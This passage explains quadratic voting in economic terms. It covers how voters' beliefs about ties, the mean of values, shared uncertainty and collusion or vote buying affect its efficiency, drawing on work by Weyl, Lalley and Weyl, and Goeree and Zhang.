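In the group of 101 with a mean of zero and σ = 1, everyone buys about 0.14 votes per unit of value. The others' votes then have a standard deviation of 1.41 and a tie density of 0.28, half of which is the same 0.14. A member whose value is 1 pays 0.14², or 0.020, which equals her expected externality payment. If σ were 2, she would buy 0.10 votes and pay 0.010, again her expected externality payment. The organiser does not need to know σ, because the members adjust their purchases until the payments are correct.

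The price level does not matter either. If votes cost 100 times as much, everyone would buy a tenth as many and pay the same amount as before, and the same side would win. Goeree and Zhang's rule is the same game with votes measured in different units. Their estimate of σ only sets the unit so that an honest bid equals the bidder's value.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that if everyone sees the same tie density, only a quadratic price always selects the option with the greater total value. If b votes cost b to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to their values raised to the power 1/(a − 1). A cubic price therefore produces the square-root bids under which Ann and Bea wrongly outvoted Cleo. An exponent of 1.5 makes people vote in proportion to the squares of their values, which gives the strongest feelings too much weight. If Cleo's value were −45, the group should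 adopt the project, but she would block it by 2,025 to 1,300. The rule approaches one person, one vote as a rises without limit, and approaches letting the person who cares most decide alone as a falls towards 1.

### What the participants have to know

The expected externality mechanism requires the organiser to know the tie density and the members to agree with her about it. Under quadratic voting the organiser doesn't need to know it, but the members still have to agree with one another. Equation (11) contains each member's own belief about ties, so if two members have the same value but one thinks a tie is twice as likely, she buys twice as many votes.

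The damage depends on whether such differences are correlated with which side people are on. Suppose values are normally distributed with a mean of zero, but supporters think a tie is somewhat more likely than opponents do. Every supporter's value then gets extra weight. The table gives the share of the efficient gain that the group keeps.

| How much more likely supporters think a tie is | 101 people | 10,000 people |
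|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 10% | 93% | less than 0.1% |
| 100% | 3% | practically none |

The problem is worse in large groups because the extra weight adds up across all supporters, while the true difference between the two sides grows only with the square root of the group's size. In a group of 10,000, a 10% disagreement is enough for supporters to win nearly every time.

Errors unrelated to people's values do much less harm, because they partly cancel out. Weyl (2015) supposes that each person multiplies the true tie density by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s. In a large group with a mean of zero, the share of the efficient gain that remains is 1/√(1 + s²), however many people vote. With s = 0.5, for example, the group keeps 89%. For normally distributed values, s would have to reach about 0.76 before quadratic voting did as badly as majority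 rule. (Weyl's figure of 57% is the variance, s².)

Even perfectly rational members face slightly different tie densities, because each person's own purchase moves the total. Whether these differences matter depends mostly on the mean.

### When the mean is zero

In their other paper, Lalley and Weyl prove that when the mean is zero, the differences disappear in large groups. They assume members draw bounded values independently from a distribution everyone knows. In every equilibrium that treats members alike, members buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values, and the share of the surplus lost tends to zero as the group grows.

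Unlike in the usual model, the payoff in theirs shifts gradually from one option to the other when the votes are nearly tied, instead of jumping at a tie. This might happen if a close result led to a recount or a compromise. They say their theorems therefore have no direct implications for Weyl's original model, in which the outcome changes abruptly.

They also conjecture that the loss is about the squared skewness of the distribution divided by 16 times the number of voters, on a scale where a coin flip has a loss of 50%. For 100 people whose values are as skewed as an exponential distribution, the loss would be 0.25%.

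### When one side is expected to win

Suppose that 1,001 people have values spread evenly between −1 and 2, so that the mean is 0.5 and the project is worth about 500 in total. If everybody bought votes in proportion to their value, the supporters would be so far ahead that a tie would be practically impossible, and nobody would have a reason to pay for votes. But if nobody else bought votes, a single opponent could block the project for almost nothing.

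In equilibrium, the supporters' lead is just large enough to deter nearly every opponent. No opponent loses more than 1 from the project, and 1 is the price of one vote, so the lead is about one vote. A supporter with a value of 1 buys only about 0.002 votes. An opponent whose value is extremely close to −1 may still gain by buying the whole vote needed to block the project. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an "extreme contrarian". They prove that equilibria have this form in large groups, provided the outcome changes quickly enough near a tie.

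The possibility of a contrarian keeps everyone else buying votes, because ties hardly ever occur without one. The more likely a contrarian is, the more votes the others buy, and the more expensive it becomes to block the project. As a result, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group. When she exists, she blocks a project worth about 500, but this happens so rarely that the average loss vanishes as a share of the surplus.

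An organiser who knew that the mean was positive could avoid even this loss by adopting the project without asking anyone. Weyl accepts that imposing the favoured option usually beats quadratic voting in large groups. He objects that someone would have to determine which option that is and could easily abuse that power.

In the intermediate case, the mean is about the size of σ/√n, and the side expected to win is only moderately likely to have the greater total value. Quadratic voting then favours the expected loser. An opponent who buys more votes moves the tie point towards the most likely vote totals, which makes a tie more likely, while a supporter who buys more moves it away from them. Opponents therefore buy slightly more votes per unit of value. By Weyl's approximation, the supporters' expected lead in votes is only half what it should be, so the group adopts the project only if its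 total value exceeds about half of the expected total.

In the group of 101 with σ = 1 and a mean of 0.1, the efficient decision is worth 10.9 on average, quadratic voting achieves about 10.5, and adopting the project without a vote would achieve 10.1. The loss from quadratic voting is largest when the mean is about 0.16. It is then 4.5% of the efficient total, and the group would do better to adopt the project without a vote. The expected externality mechanism avoids this bias by charging opponents more than supporters for a report of the same size, but the organiser must know the mean to do that.

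### When nobody knows the distribution

The bias towards the expected loser also appears when people are uncertain about a common factor that affects everyone's values. In a large group, nearly all ties occur in one state of that factor, so people buy votes in proportion to their values and to the probability they give that state. If the project is the favourite, a tie requires more opposition than expected. Opponents treat their own opposition as evidence that others are opposed too, so they think a tie is more likely and buy more votes than supporters with equally strong values.

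Suppose each member's value is the sum of a common part with a mean of 1 and a personal part with a mean of zero, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A large group should adopt the project whenever the common part is positive. Under quadratic voting, it does so only when the common part exceeds 0.25, and it loses 0.8% of the efficient total as a result. A majority vote would lose nothing, because the personal parts are symmetric, so the median value equals the average.

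Majority voting does badly when one side cares much more than the other. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, Weyl puts the inefficiency at 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority rule, where 50% again corresponds to a coin flip. The inefficiency of quadratic voting never exceeds 5% in his examples. The bias is self-limiting, since opponents buy more votes only because they expect to lose, and they would stop expecting this if the bias made them the favourites.

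None of this is a theorem. Weyl's 2015 paper divides its unproved results into "claims", of which he was at least 90% confident, and "conjectures", of which he was about 75% confident. The results on shared uncertainty rest on a conjecture. In his 2013 draft, Weyl had promised to prove the main results in the next version. The table compares the results stated in that draft with what Lalley and Weyl later proved.

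| Case | Weyl's 2013 draft | Later theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of zero | The loss falls in proportion to 1/n | The loss vanishes, but the rate is a conjecture |
| Fixed non-zero mean, bounded values | The loss falls in proportion to 1/n | The loss vanishes, and contrarians appear with a probability of order 1/n |
| Fixed non-zero mean, some extremely large values | The loss falls more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/√n | None |
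| Mean of about σ/√n | The loss does not vanish but stays below 4.5% | None |
| Shared uncertainty | The loss is usually small and favours the expected loser | None |

The theorems also apply to people who know what each option is worth to them. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, published in November 2025, considers voters who hold different pieces of information. It finds that uncertainty can make quadratic voting do worse than a rule with a linear price, because the rising price of votes discourages well-informed people from buying enough to convey what they know.

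According to *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024), Eguia and colleagues showed that a quadratic rule for three or more options also approaches full efficiency under some assumptions.

### Collusion and the sale of votes

Because the price per vote rises as a person buys more, people have a reason to split purchases among themselves. If m people coordinate, they spend least by each buying the same number of votes, and together they buy about m times as many as they would separately. How much this matters again depends on the mean value.

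When the mean is zero, the agreement is hard to enforce. In the group of 101, two supporters with values of 1 would each buy 0.14 votes if they acted alone. As a pair, they do best if each buys about 0.28, which raises each one's payment from 0.02 to 0.08. But either could gain 0.02 by secretly going back to 0.14. This gain grows with the square of the difference between the agreed purchase and what each would buy alone, so agreements that require the largest changes are the least stable.

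When the mean is not zero, a few people can block a valuable project at little cost. In the group of 1,001 with values between −1 and 2, blocking the project takes about one vote, which costs 1. If two opponents buy half a vote each, they pay only 0.25 apiece. If their values are −0.3, both gain from the deal, and neither wants to back out, because the project would then pass. If values are in thousands of dollars, they block a project worth about $500,000 for $250 each. This is more than the $15 each that a similar pair paid under the expected externality mechanism, but not enough to deter them. Ten opponents could block it for $10 each, and one person posing as ten would pay $100 instead of $1,000.

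In the abstract of his 2013 draft, Weyl stated that collusion by a small group does not significantly reduce efficiency. In his 2015 paper, he withdrew this claim for cases where nobody outside the group expects the collusion. He estimated that three to seven people could then be enough to reduce efficiency significantly, even in an electorate as large as California's, and called this "hardly better" than the two needed against the pivotal tax or the expected externality mechanism.

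His main defence is that other voters who suspect a conspiracy would think a tie more likely and buy more votes, which would raise the cost of overturning the result. In the California example, he estimates that collusion by the 100 strongest opponents, if everyone expected it, would raise the inefficiency from about 0.06% to 0.5%, and that it would take roughly a thousand colluders to do significant harm. The pivotal tax and the expected externality mechanism lack this protection. Under the pivotal tax, an honest member who suspects collusion has no reason to change her report, and under the expected externality mechanism she has no way to make the attack expensive. But the defence works only if voters correctly judge how likely a conspiracy is, which adds to what they already have to know about ties.

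Outsiders could also buy votes. Goeree and Zhang give the example of an extreme voter who would pay 10,000 for 100 votes. If she instead bought 10 votes and paid 99 other people to buy 10 each, she would get 1,000 votes for the same money. A forum discussion, *quadratic voting and collusion*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warning that quadratic rules become "one-dollar-one-vote" if people can sell their votes. He concludes that votes must be so private that a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to. A buyer then could not check whether the people she paid had voted as agreed.

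A common objection is that people who care a lot could buy the decision. Goeree and Zhang reply that such people already try to buy elections through campaign contributions, and that under their rule the money at least goes to the other voters. Critics also object to selling influence for money when wealth is unequal. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper replaces money with "voice credits", which a society could hand out equally and people could spend across many decisions. Voice credits do not work for a single decision, because everyone would spend all their credits if they had no other use for them. Lalley and Weyl also advise against using the rule in politics or corporate governance until smaller experiments have tested it further.

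If the members of a union agree to vote together, they multiply their influence whether or not the agreement is public. People who care just as much but have no organisation lack this advantage. One participant in the forum discussion argues that an open alliance, such as that between the Teamsters union and the American civil rights movement, is not collusion because it deceives nobody. That may settle the moral question, but an open alliance affects the decision in the same way as a secret one. A secret ballot weakens both, since each member can buy fewer votes than she promised without the others knowing.
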